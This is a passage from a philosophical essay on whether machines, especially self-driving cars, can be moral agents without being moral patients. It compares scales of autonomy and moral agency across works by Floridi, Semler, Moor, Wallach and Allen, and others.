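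Oedipus is a poor model for a car, because he was capable of responsibility and escapes blame on the grounds that he didn't know who his parents were. The dog is a closer match. Floridi and Sanders propose modifying, disconnecting or deleting machines that do evil, but we could do any of these without thinking of the machine as an agent. A company might patch a robotaxi's software or take the car off the road, just as it would repair a car with worn brakes or take it off the road.

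They also don't describe such machines as agents that aren't patients. For them, a moral patient is anything that others can act upon for good or evil, and they say that artificial agents can be patients in this sense. The 2011 reprint of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* begins by listing the possible relations between the class of agents and the class of patients. It calls the idea that the classes have no members in common "utterly unrealistic". Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply that phrase to any agent that isn't a patient, but the reprint calls views that allow such an agent "only slightly more promising", because this "pure agent" would have to be something like Aristotle's God, who affects the world and can never be affected by it. It is unclear what role such a being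 could have in guiding human conduct.

This reasoning depends on the broad sense of "patient". A vandal can smash a robotaxi's sensors, so the car is nothing like Aristotle's God, but the question is whether the vandal wrongs the car or only its owner. An agent can be easy to damage even though nobody can wrong it, and such an agent would not be supernatural. So if we use "patient" in its ordinary sense, rather than Floridi and Sanders's, the three criteria do make some machines agents that nobody can wrong.

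### How agency and patienthood could come apart

Formosa and colleagues argue more directly for the possibility of an agent that isn't a patient. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Basic agency is the capacity to respond to one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't require consciousness.
2. A machine without consciousness might be able to weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new cases, which could make it a moral agent of a limited kind.
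3. A moral patient must be able to register, in conscious experience, that its interests have been promoted or frustrated.
4. So the machine could be a limited moral agent without being a moral patient.

Their example for step 1 is a bacterium, which moves towards food and away from harmful substances, presumably without being aware of anything.

Formosa and colleagues illustrate step 2 with toasters. If a toaster has a light that warns people when it is hot, the designer did all the moral thinking. They don't think a toaster would be a moral agent even if it turned on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people, since it could do so little else. They have in mind a machine that can analyse complicated situations and weigh competing principles in unfamiliar cases. They think the most promising way to build one is Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's hybrid approach, in which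 ethical principles constrain what the machine learns from examples. A self-driving car that chose only its path and speed might still be too much like the toaster to be a moral agent.

In step 3 they require consciousness, but not sentience. They consider an imaginary "Vulcan" who has experiences, none of which feel good or bad. The Vulcan could still be aware that someone had frustrated its interests, and they think this is enough to make it a patient. Someone who ties patienthood to pleasure and suffering would disagree about the Vulcan but would accept that a machine with no experiences isn't a patient. Mogensen's view that autonomy can deserve respect without welfare is a more serious objection to step 3.

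Formosa and colleagues defend this conclusion only conditionally. They say they are exploring what would follow if moral agency didn't require consciousness, and are neither assuming nor arguing that it doesn't. They also say that the link between consciousness and patienthood needs much more defence than they give it, and that ecosystems, which some people regard as patients, may be a problem for it. They allow that a machine might only appear to deliberate. A philosopher like Himma, who thinks that deliberation requires consciousness, can therefore accept their conditional claim and still deny that a machine could be an agent without being a patient.

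Unlike Floridi and Sanders, they conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they read the same three criteria more strictly. In their view, these systems only seem to have goals, because they optimise objectives that people have set for them and can't go beyond their training. A self-driving car has machine autonomy but no aims of its own, so it ranks below the bacterium. The bacterium didn't choose its aims either, since evolution built them in, but finding food keeps it alive, whereas getting a passenger to the airport does nothing for the car. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why a goal has to serve the agent's own survival before pursuing it counts as agency.

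### Semler's four capacities

Formosa and colleagues leave open whether moral agency requires consciousness. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that it doesn't. She imagines philosophers helping engineers try to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and she asks how far they could get.

Semler sets a higher standard for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do. She holds that a moral agent can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She also grants that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that the contents of its mental states are available to its memory and reasoning. A robot could have that without experiencing anything. She then argues that experience isn't required for any of the four capacities that seem most likely to require it.

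The robot must be able to act, not merely move. On the standard theory, an intentional action is an event caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these states needn't feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. People also raise their arms or press the brake pedal without noticing that they intend to.

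Desire is the hardest of these states for her. Some philosophers explain desire in terms of pleasure, and Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire. This distinguishes a desire from the pleasure of satisfying it, but it doesn't show that a being that had never been able to feel anything could have desires. All her examples are of conscious people with some mental states they don't feel, and her opponents can say that those states count as beliefs and desires only because the person who has them is conscious.

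A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. On Semler's account, having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately. She allows that this may be demanding. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, for example, should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should probably also be able to tell moral rules from conventions. The robot wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno has compared someone without moral emotions to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours. He thinks this person would miss part of what "red" means. Semler answers that denying that a blind person has a concept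 of red sets the bar too high.

The next capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which means acting differently when the morally relevant facts differ, and because they differ. Semler divides it into three abilities:

- noticing the features of a situation that matter morally
- treating those features as considerations for or against an action
- changing one's decision accordingly, so that one would have decided differently if the reasons had been different

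Suppose someone is choosing between two routes home, and taking the quicker one would injure a bystander. To be a moral agent, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury against that route, and be able to take the other route for that reason. Semler argues that a robot could do all this using descriptions and facts instead of feelings. If it believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger as a result, it has acted for a moral reason. Véliz says we must also feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler agrees that people often do, but points out that we sometimes follow an argument without feeling its force, and that fear or self-interest can pull us the wrong way.

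I don't see how examples like these could persuade Véliz, because she would deny that the robot wants to do what is right. For her, nothing matters to a being without feelings. For Semler, a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, and a robot could have one. They seem to disagree mainly about what a desire is.

The last capacity is moral understanding. Someone might follow moral rules perfectly and have no idea why they are right. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose it is wrong to park across a fire exit because people may need to get out. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out from the facts that parking there is wrong and, if told that it is wrong, say why. She can also do both for similar cases, such as a blocked ambulance bay. None of these abilities obviously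 requires experience. Present-day chatbots produce text that looks like success at most of them, so whether they pass the test depends largely on whether producing the text is the same as having the ability.

The usual objection is that understanding also takes empathy. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Psychopaths tend to be good at the first and poor at the second, and some philosophers conclude that moral agents need affective empathy. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may fall short of moral agency because they are bad at governing themselves rationally.

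Véliz's version of the objection is harder to answer, because she requires only that a moral agent have some idea of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that a person who has been sad shouldn't assume she understands depression, and that we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its pain. The first example shows that a little experience isn't enough for understanding, and the second that we don't need the particular experience in question, but neither shows that a being with no experience could understand what is bad about pain. Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is "to some extent, speculative". She still thinks her opponents need to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain would help a being understand the rest of morality.

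Semler also considers whether the robot would have any motive to behave well. People help others partly because it feels good, but few philosophers think this is their only motive, and she sees no reason a robot couldn't want people's lives to go well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

The argument doesn't imply that today's robotaxis are moral agents. We have little reason to think that a car that brakes for a child but drives over a paper bag has a concept of wrongness or could understand why hitting the child would be wrong. Semler herself says that cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents, and that we are a long way from building an artificial one.

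### Tollon on patienthood as a condition of agency

Tollon argues against requiring moral agents to be moral patients, a condition someone might insist on even if Semler is right about all four capacities. He first claims that the organic view, which Torrance described, relies on a notion of sentience modelled too closely on humans, and so fails to show that machines can't be patients. He then argues that this failure doesn't matter for agency, because agency need not require patienthood. He thinks machines might conceivably become patients one day, but that there is already a strong case that some are moral agents or soon will be.

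Dropping the condition does not answer Torrance's claim that moral reasoning requires feeling. Torrance allows that a machine without feelings might recognise which beings can suffer and predict how its actions will affect them, but he thinks its understanding would be merely intellectual. Tollon's answer is functionalist, meaning he looks at what a system does rather than what, if anything, it is like to be that system.

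Tollon goes further than Floridi and Sanders, who call machines accountable but not responsible. He thinks that a machine may one day be morally responsible for events for which no human is, and that this could be true even if there were no way to punish the machine. His view that agents don't have to be patients doesn't require this claim, since someone could accept that view and still think that no machine will be responsible for anything.

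### Whether machine agency depends on the separation

Even if every moral agent must also be a moral patient, this rules out artificial moral agents only if no machine could ever be a patient. That is a separate claim, and few people could say they know it to be true.

The answer depends on the machine and on what makes something a patient.

| Machine | Would it be a patient? | If every agent had to be a patient, could it be an agent? |
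|---|---|---|
| Has no experiences, and patienthood requires consciousness | No | No |
| Has no experiences, but its autonomy deserves respect | Yes | Yes |
| Has experiences, none of which feel good or bad | Yes for Formosa and colleagues; no if patienthood requires sentience | Depends on the previous answer |
| Is sentient | Yes, on most views | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the rule about patients wouldn't exclude the machine. The machine would still need whatever else moral agency requires.

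If patienthood requires feeling, or at least consciousness, the "only if" claim is true of a machine that feels nothing, but not of machines in general, because a sentient robot that could deliberate about what it ought to do would be another route to artificial moral agency. Himma and Torrance could both accept such a robot as an agent without changing their views on consciousness.

Mogensen's view, in the table's second row, gives a third route. Semler notes that on some accounts patienthood doesn't require consciousness, and that her robot would then have some moral status and some rights. On the Kantian view, the robot would become a patient by becoming an agent, so nobody could build an agent that can't be wronged. To show that a machine could be an agent without being a patient, we therefore need a view about what makes something a patient, as well as the claim that machines can be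 agents without feeling anything.

### Whether this finds moral agency in machines or redefines it

Many critics say that these arguments make machines count as moral agents by changing what "moral agent" means. The objection applies most clearly to Floridi and Sanders, who extend a term for beings that we can hold to moral requirements so that it covers email filters. They are open about this, and describe the inclusion of artificial agents as the main "cost" of their approach. Semler agrees with them that moral agents needn't be conscious, but still classes their account as highly revisionary.

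Brey (2014) proposes a different term, "moral factor", for anything that is part of a network of people and artefacts and has moral implications there. A self-driving car's braking software would be a moral factor, because it affects who gets hurt. He thinks some future robots may deliberate in ways that make them resemble human moral agents, but would probably still lack important features of human agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction for the opposite purpose, to show how humans and computers differ. This is fair, because two agents may look alike at one level only because that level leaves out the features that matter.

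Floridi and Sanders can reply that we already separate being the source of an action from being to blame for it. Parents tell a small child that she did something bad before she is old enough to be responsible, and people praise a rescue dog. But parents do this partly to turn the child into someone who will be responsible, and people who praise the dog don't think it would have failed in a duty if it had stopped to chase a squirrel. I think the objection succeeds. Floridi and Sanders show that a machine can be a source of good and evil worth identifying and correcting, which Brey could accept. They haven't shown that it can do wrong in the way the passenger does if she sees the child and doesn't use the emergency lever.

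The objection is less effective against Semler, because she keeps the usual requirements and argues that a robot could meet them. She answers the charge that she has diluted moral agency by saying that her robot acts for moral reasons and can be responsible. Anyone who replies that only consciously intended actions count has to explain why, and may find that they have excluded much of what people do without thinking. She concedes that her argument won't convince those who think moral responsibility is centrally about emotions. It also won't convince anyone who thinks real desires depend on feeling. But these people disagree with her about what responsibility and desire are, and it would be unfair to accuse her of changing the subject.

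Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, rejects an assumption behind the objection, that whether a machine is a moral agent is a fact to be discovered. Societies keep remaking both their artefacts and their ethical systems, so in Bryson's view the place of AI systems in society is for people to decide and can't be discovered by investigation. That seems right about some things, such as whether to fine a robotaxi for an illegal turn. But fining robotaxis wouldn't give them moral concepts or an understanding of why the turn was dangerous, so we would still have to ask whether they had those capacities.

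## Whether moral agency comes in degrees that follow a vehicle's autonomy

People who hope to build artificial moral agents usually say that moral agency comes in kinds or degrees. If only a being with all the moral capacities of a normal adult counted as a moral agent, no car on the road would qualify, and a driverless taxi would be no more a moral agent than a bicycle. They find this standard unhelpful, even if they think it is true, because it gives engineers no way to tell whether one machine handles moral situations better than another, or what to work on next.

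In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) took this approach to driverless trains, which they called "ethically oblivious". They acknowledged that people often take moral agency to require sentience and free will, and they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. But they thought engineers could leave these questions open and still try to make machines act as if they were moral agents. A train that unknowingly harms someone may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but the people on the track are still at risk.

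SAE levels rank cars by how much of the driving they do. Whether a car at a higher level is also more of a moral agent depends on what a scale of moral agency should measure.

### Moor's four kinds

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the most widely cited classification, which runs from ethical impact agents to full ethical agents. Anything whose actions have ethical consequences is an ethical impact agent, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like the devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what should be done, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality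 (mental states that are about things).

Moor thinks explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. A car that stops at every red light acts according to a good rule. If it worked out from a general principle of preventing injury that it should edge past a red light to let an ambulance through, it would be closer to acting from ethics.

Moor's kinds of agent don't rank machines by how well they behave, since he allows for unethical versions, such as a computer that sends spam because of a virus. A machine can also belong to more than one kind.

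Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, which are advanced enough to be interesting "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist". He answers the objection that a machine can't do ethics without consciousness by pointing out that a chess program isn't conscious and still plays well. The comparison works if doing ethics well means reaching good decisions, as playing chess well means making good moves. Véliz would say that a moral agent must also care about the people its decisions affect. But she and Moor could agree about what a particular robot can do, and even that it isn't a full ethical agent, and disagree only about whether to call it a moral agent at all.

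Moor wants to judge a robot's ethical competence by evidence, one area at a time. Observers could compare its decisions with those of good human decision-makers, or ask it to justify them. He prefers the second test because people often disagree about the right decision. That test is less convincing now that language models can write a persuasive justification for almost anything, including a swerve that another part of a car's software had already chosen.

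Treating the four kinds as four amounts of one thing is also misleading. The first kind depends on a thing's effects and the second on its designers' precautions. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* gives an ordinary knife as an example of an ethical impact agent, and the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal as an implicit one. The plastic knife is safer, but it isn't slightly more of a moral agent. The machine itself does nothing like moral reasoning until the third kind, so that is the earliest point at which it makes sense to speak of a degree of moral agency.

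### Wallach and Allen's two dimensions

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen grade technologies on two separate scales. The magazine Yale Scientific describes these as autonomy, or what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or what information it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy because it can turn on the heating, and it is sensitive to temperature.

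The thermostat shows how loosely people can use the second term. Temperature matters morally if a frail ninety-year-old man lives in the flat, but the thermostat doesn't respond to his frailty and would heat an empty flat in the same way. A scale of moral agency should measure sensitivity to the facts that make an action right or wrong.

Wallach and Allen use the two dimensions to distinguish three grades of morality. In *operational morality*, the designers build their own values into the machine. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes this as developing from engineers' ordinary concern with safety. In *functional morality*, the machine can itself assess and respond to some moral challenges. Adult humans have *full morality*.

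A machine's autonomy and its ethical sensitivity can vary independently. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on medical ethics, handles morally relevant facts about patients but leaves every action to a human. Wallach and Allen count both as examples of functional morality, so you can't tell from that label alone which of the two a machine has more of.

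Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, turns their scheme into something closer to a single scale with three levels. Tools such as search engines have operational morality. Assistants, which have more autonomy and social awareness, follow built-in ethical rules and have functional morality. Artificial moral agents are at the top and can reflect on their own moral behaviour, argue about it and adjust it. A single scale is easier to remember, but it hides the cases in which autonomy and sensitivity don't rise together, which are common in driving.

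Even the scheme's inventors didn't think machines had reached its higher levels. Allen (2011) wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles, "let alone understanding them", still seemed a remote prospect.

### Three driving systems on both schemes

| System | SAE level | Moor's kind | Wallach and Allen's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Doesn't count as driving automation | Implicit | Operational |
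| Driver assistance that steers and controls speed | 2 | Implicit | Operational |
| Driverless taxi | 4 | Implicit, unless it weighs moral considerations | Functional because of its autonomy, with limited sensitivity |

Automatic emergency braking is much like Moor's aircraft warnings, except that it acts instead of only warning. Engineers decided in advance that a sudden stop is better than a collision, and the system applies their decision when its sensors detect an imminent collision. It acts autonomously for perhaps a second at a time. It responds to distance and closing speed, and possibly to whether the object looks like a person.

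A Level 2 system may steer and control speed for an hour, so it has much more autonomy than emergency braking. But its makers rely on the driver to notice a wobbling cyclist or children pushing each other at a bus stop, so the system needs no more moral sensitivity. It could even have what Moor calls a built-in vice if it works so smoothly that drivers stop watching the road.

A driverless taxi is harder to classify. Nobody in the car is driving, so its software has to respond to pedestrians, cyclists and ambulances. It will brake for a child and drive over a paper bag, which looks like sensitivity to a moral difference, but a taxi could do this just by classifying objects and predicting their paths. Such a taxi would not recognise that someone needed help. If a woman stood in the road waving her arms because her husband had collapsed on the pavement, a human driver would see a reason to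 help, while the taxi would treat her as a pedestrian in its way and stop or go round her.

So a taxi that works this way is an implicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a car that would be an explicit ethical agent. When it can't avoid a crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, on the grounds that this will maximise happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version today.

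It is not clear what makes this car an explicit agent. Programmers who never thought about happiness could build a second car that simply swerves towards the smaller number of pedestrians. Both cars would count the same people and make the same turn. If the only difference is that the first car's programmers called the number "happiness", it is odd to say that only the first car makes a moral judgement. The difference would be real if the first car could apply its principle in other situations, for example to work out that it should also slow down near a school. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and the range of situations in which a car can apply a principle seems a reasonable measure of that degree.

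### Whether more automation brings more moral sensitivity

SAE levels don't measure which facts a driving system takes into account or why it responds to them, so a car could have the highest SAE level and still rank lowest in moral agency.

A Level 5 car could run software that minimises the owner's expected repair bills. It could drive anywhere a skilled human could. It would drive well in most traffic, because hitting people usually damages the car. But if it had to choose between hitting a small child and hitting a concrete post, it would hit the child. This car would have as much machine autonomy as any car could have, but no sensitivity to the facts that make hitting people wrong.

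A chatbot in the dashboard of a parked car might have no control over the engine, steering or brakes. Suppose the owner has drunk three glasses of wine and asks it whether to drive a friend with chest pains to hospital. The chatbot might point out the risk to other road users and tell him to call an ambulance. If he adds that a sober neighbour has offered to drive, it might change its advice. The chatbot may not understand any of this, but its output varies with many more of the morally relevant facts than the Level 5 car's steering does.

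Engineers can raise a car's automation level by simplifying its surroundings, without making the car more sensitive to moral considerations. Level 4 airport shuttles that run on closed tracks, for example, hardly ever face a moral problem. Dignum describes smart highways where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles and keeps them out of moral dilemmas.

Autonomy and ethics are still linked in practice. Moor argues that as robots become more autonomous, people will need to give them more ethical capabilities. A company that removes the human driver removes someone who could have noticed the waving woman, and it has to decide what the car should do without him. But a machine can need these capabilities without having them. The need also doesn't rise steadily with the SAE level, since a Level 4 shuttle on a closed track needs less moral sensitivity than a Level 4 taxi in a crowded city.

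Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defend a much closer link. They argue that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical because, in the deontological tradition, which bases ethics on duty, ethics constrains an autonomous agent from within. On their view, people are wrong to picture such a machine as setting its own agenda, free from ethical constraints. This may well be right about autonomy in the Kantian sense, which is closer to personal autonomy than to anything in SAE's standard. A taxi can go from Level 4 to Level 5 without getting any closer to governing itself by principles it accepts.

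### Vehicle agency levels

The transport research paper *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate scale for agency, with five illustrative levels. It defines a vehicle's agency by its capacity to interpret or form goals, reason about alternatives, deal with people and other machines, adapt, and use outside tools.

| Agency level | What the vehicle can do | One of their examples |
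|---|---|---|
| 0, non-agentic | Carry out fixed tasks | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1, context-aware | Adapt to traffic and weather | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, dialogic | Act on general requests in simple language | Responding to "take me to a quiet place" |
| 3, adaptive | Clear up vague goals in conversation and explain its plans | Explaining why a detour is needed |
| 4, ethical, social and reflective | Handle ethical dilemmas, form its own goals within limits, and justify its decisions | Booking its own repairs and telling the city about road damage |

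Yu and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as independent dimensions, so these levels don't follow SAE's. A driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic is at agency Level 1. A driverless taxi that takes an address from an app and reroutes around traffic jams may also be at Level 1, although it does all the driving. A car with a human driver could have a great deal of agency if its onboard assistant were good enough.

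They illustrate the difference with a passenger who has a heart attack in a self-driving car. A car with little agency might carry on to the office, while one with more might detect that something is wrong, call the emergency services and head for a hospital. This distinction is useful and closer to what people want from a morally sensitive car than anything in the SAE levels.

It is less clear that a vehicle at the top level would be a moral agent. A car could book repairs and report potholes using planning and communication, without any grasp of right and wrong, even though the level's name includes the word "ethical". Yu and colleagues list ethical reasoning as one of six capabilities, which also include natural language and tool use, and suppose that it appears at Level 2 and strengthens from there. The six may not develop together, so a car might talk fluently and order its own tyres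 but still drive past the waving woman.

They also do not argue that a vehicle with more agency is better. They mention that such a vehicle might choose to save the greatest number of people instead of its owner, and might raise false alarms or get in the way of the police. They want clear legal and ethical limits on how far vehicles intervene in public emergencies.

### Evans and colleagues on the term "artificial moral agent"

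Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, think it is a mistake to look for moral agency in cars at all. They begin with a view they find in machine ethics, that AI systems can make deliberate decisions about right and wrong. In their account, this view encourages the public to believe that machines are moral agents. It then seems to follow that machines are responsible for their actions, and perhaps that they should have legal or social personhood, with rights and duties. They reject the view at the start of this chain, for roughly these reasons:

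1. A computer can only run algorithms, and machine learning is itself an algorithmic process that builds statistical models from data.
2. The computer doesn't understand what its symbols and numbers stand for. Programmers and users supply the meaning, so labelling a picture "cat" gives the machine no knowledge of what a real cat is.
3. Ethical deliberation requires a grasp of concepts such as dignity and justice, and of a context that includes history and society. Nobody can reduce these to calculations or numerical parameters.
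4. So machines can't determine ethical values or make ethical decisions, although their actions can have ethical effects on people.

They conclude that people "naturally, but wrongly" project moral agency onto machines, and that a car's action has a moral dimension only from a human point of view.

This conclusion applies equally to every automated vehicle. Levels of automation play no part in the argument, and Evans and colleagues set aside "autonomous" as another confusing concept. They also don't discuss whether a car could be a moral patient. The closest they come is the remark about personhood and rights, so their case doesn't depend on the claim that nobody can wrong a car. They endorse van Wynsberghe and Robbins only in general terms, without going through the pair's arguments. They say the pair "rightly criticize" the views that machines need robust simulations of human moral reasoning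 and that people must develop artificial moral agents to interact successfully with machines.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Semler would answer that having a concept is largely a matter of using it accurately, and that running on algorithms doesn't rule this out. Evans and colleagues also write that a statistical learning system has no causal link between its inputs and outputs, only correlations. This can't be literally true, since an image of a child can cause a car to brake. They probably mean that the system has learned which things occur together, but not which cause which. That limitation is serious, but it might be smaller in a future system, so it doesn't show that machines differ in kind from moral agents.

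Evans and colleagues don't put self-driving cars in the same class as toasters, however. They imagine a coffee machine with no coin slot, whose program determines which of the customers in front of it get a cup. After a while people notice that it often serves young men and never serves old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour looks like discrimination to the people in the queue. Evans and colleagues call this a "spontaneously acting machine" because it starts its own actions instead of waiting for a command. They see a self-driving car as another such machine and argue that its designers have to limit the harm it can do. They developed Ethical Valence Theory for this purpose. It makes the car weigh different people's claims to safety, using priorities that humans have set.

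Evans and colleagues want cars to behave as if they were moral agents in situations where society expects moral agency, which is close to what Allen and colleagues wanted from machines in general. Formosa and Ryan would probably classify a car that weighs claims to safety as a simple explicit ethical agent. Evans and colleagues don't consider it a moral agent at all, and attribute the moral agency to the people who design, manufacture and deploy it. This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what people ask when something goes wrong. Someone who thinks the car made a moral judgement may ask why it judged badly, whereas Evans and colleagues would ask who chose the priorities.

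### Etzioni and Etzioni on "autonomous" cars

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, also deny that cars have moral agency, but unlike Evans and colleagues they discuss autonomy at length and accept that it comes in degrees. A hammer has none. A basic satnav has a little, because it compares routes and recommends one, and a satnav that reroutes around an accident has more. Machines equipped with AI have more still. They think this means only that such machines could do more harm and so need ethical guidance, not that they are any more able to make ethical choices.

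They object to the word "autonomous" because people associate it with liberty and self-government. They cite the military ethicist George Lucas, who points out that a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile can both adapt to unforeseen circumstances with little human oversight, but neither can abandon its mission on moral grounds. They also like Brad Templeton's remark that a robot will be truly autonomous when someone tells it to go to work and it goes to the beach.

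The word "autonomous" can also make people too reluctant to interfere. Rewiring an autonomous person's brain would be horrifying, but Etzioni and Etzioni see nothing wrong with reprogramming a car that has started to speed, since cars are unfeeling tools. This is a good reason to think that reprogramming doesn't wrong the car, but unless every moral agent must also be a moral patient, it isn't a reason to think that the car can't do wrong. To support that conclusion, they need their separate claim that machines lack the basic attributes of moral agents, which they assert more than they argue for.

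Their main argument is that cars don't need moral agency. Legislators have already made many of the ethical decisions in driving, so a car at a stop sign only has to stop. Where the law leaves a choice, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, they think the owner should decide. They suggest an "ethics bot", a program that would infer someone's values from their behaviour and pass instructions to the car. For an owner who buys recycled paper and gives to an environmental charity, it might tell the car to switch off its engine at stops. For the rare crash that neither the law nor the bot covers, they would let the car choose at random and have no-fault insurance compensate whoever is hurt.

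This works well for stop signs, but less well when the law conflicts with considerate driving, as when a car could give a cyclist more room by crossing a solid line. Engineers can write exceptions for cases they foresee, and regulators can approve them. But somebody has to decide what the car should do in cases nobody foresaw, and knowing what paper the owner prefers won't help much. Etzioni and Etzioni have shown only that humans can make most of a car's moral decisions in advance.

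They also distinguish "AI partners", which assist people, from "AI minds", which aim to replace them. Their example of a partner is Tesla's Autopilot, and their example of a mind is Google's car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. They concede that if machines with minds ever act truly on their own, people will have to treat them as if they were moral agents with some responsibility for what they do. This concession matters more now than it did in 2017, because Google's project became Waymo, whose taxis now carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Under the 2017 classification, those taxis seem to be AI minds.

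The autonomy of Waymo's taxis does not make them moral agents. Etzioni and Etzioni's distinction conflates taking over a human's job with having a mind that could do wrong. A taxi with no steering wheel has taken over the driver's job, but its passengers still choose where it goes, and its makers still choose what it is built to avoid. Etzioni and Etzioni make this point themselves with their example of the missile, and they should have stuck to it.

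### A scale with a threshold

Someone who thinks moral agency comes in degrees can accept much of what these critics say, because a scale can have a threshold. Water at 80°C is nearer to boiling than water at 20°C, but neither is boiling. Similarly, one car could be closer to moral agency than another even though neither is a moral agent.

Formosa and Ryan reserve "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit and full ethical agents, because they think "agent" makes little sense for something like a kettle, which can burn someone's hand but doesn't act in any meaningful way. They allow degrees among artificial moral agents, from a machine that can handle moral problems in one area, such as driving, to one that can handle them anywhere. They cite the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks of robots' moral agency as a continuum. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* sets a higher threshold and argues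 that a moral machine would have to be a full moral agent, not merely something that models moral behaviour. Yu and colleagues also call agency a continuum, but think that beyond some point a vehicle belongs in a new category.

Where the threshold lies may also affect what people owe to machines. Moor thinks that robots short of full ethical agency would have no rights, so people could repair or reprogram them. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, argues that people could begin to have obligations to a machine once it reaches Wallach and Allen's functional morality. This threshold is surprisingly low if an autopilot can reach it through autonomy alone. Scheessele's view is more plausible if he requires real sensitivity to moral facts, but then a driverless taxi might not reach the threshold.

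The threshold doesn't have to be sharp. Formosa and Ryan admit that the border between implicit and explicit agency will be unclear for some machines. Similarly, a child doesn't become responsible for what she does on an exact day, yet a five-year-old and a thirty-year-old clearly differ in responsibility.

A more serious problem is that moving up a scale brings something closer to a threshold only if the scale measures the property the threshold depends on. If moral agency depends on responding to moral reasons, raising a car's SAE level doesn't in itself bring it closer to moral agency, because the car can do more of the driving without responding to any more of those reasons. And if Himma is right that moral agency requires consciousness, even a car that became steadily better at weighing moral considerations might get no closer to the threshold.

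## Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case against building artificial moral agents

Engineers who want to move machines up a scale of moral agency need a reason for doing so. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons offered by people in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines ethical reasoning. They think none of these reasons is good enough. The paper came out online in 2018 and in print in 2019, so later writers often date it 2019.

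Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the people who want to build artificial moral agents haven't justified the project. They leave it to others to work out whether anyone could build one, and how. They conclude that machine ethicists now have to come up with better reasons, and that in the meantime there should be a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count a machine as an artificial moral agent only if its moral reasoning goes "beyond safety and security decisions". A car that brakes for a child because its makers built it not to hit people is making a safety decision, so it isn't an artificial moral agent. A car that refused to drive a man to his ex-wife's house because he had said he was going to hurt her would be a better candidate. In Moor's terms, they object to building explicit ethical agents, and Formosa and Ryan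 read them as saying that we should build only implicit ones.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry partly about what such machines would lead people to believe. If a robot seems to reason morally, people may start asking whether it is responsible for what it does or deserves rights and protections. They may infer that because it looks like a moral agent, it is also a moral patient.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say they have found six reasons for building artificial moral agents, but they discuss seven under separate headings: inevitability, preventing harm, complexity, public trust, preventing misuse, better moral judgement and a better understanding of morality. Their conclusion lists six, leaving out preventing harm. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, also count six, but leave out complexity instead. The eight contributors mostly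 respond separately and often disagree, though they all think research on these machines is worthwhile. Formosa and Ryan respond to all seven reasons.

### Inevitability, the therapy dog and Corti

Wallach and Allen have called artificial moral agents "in a weak sense, inevitable". On this view, robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where they can badly hurt people, and they will need moral reasoning to work there.

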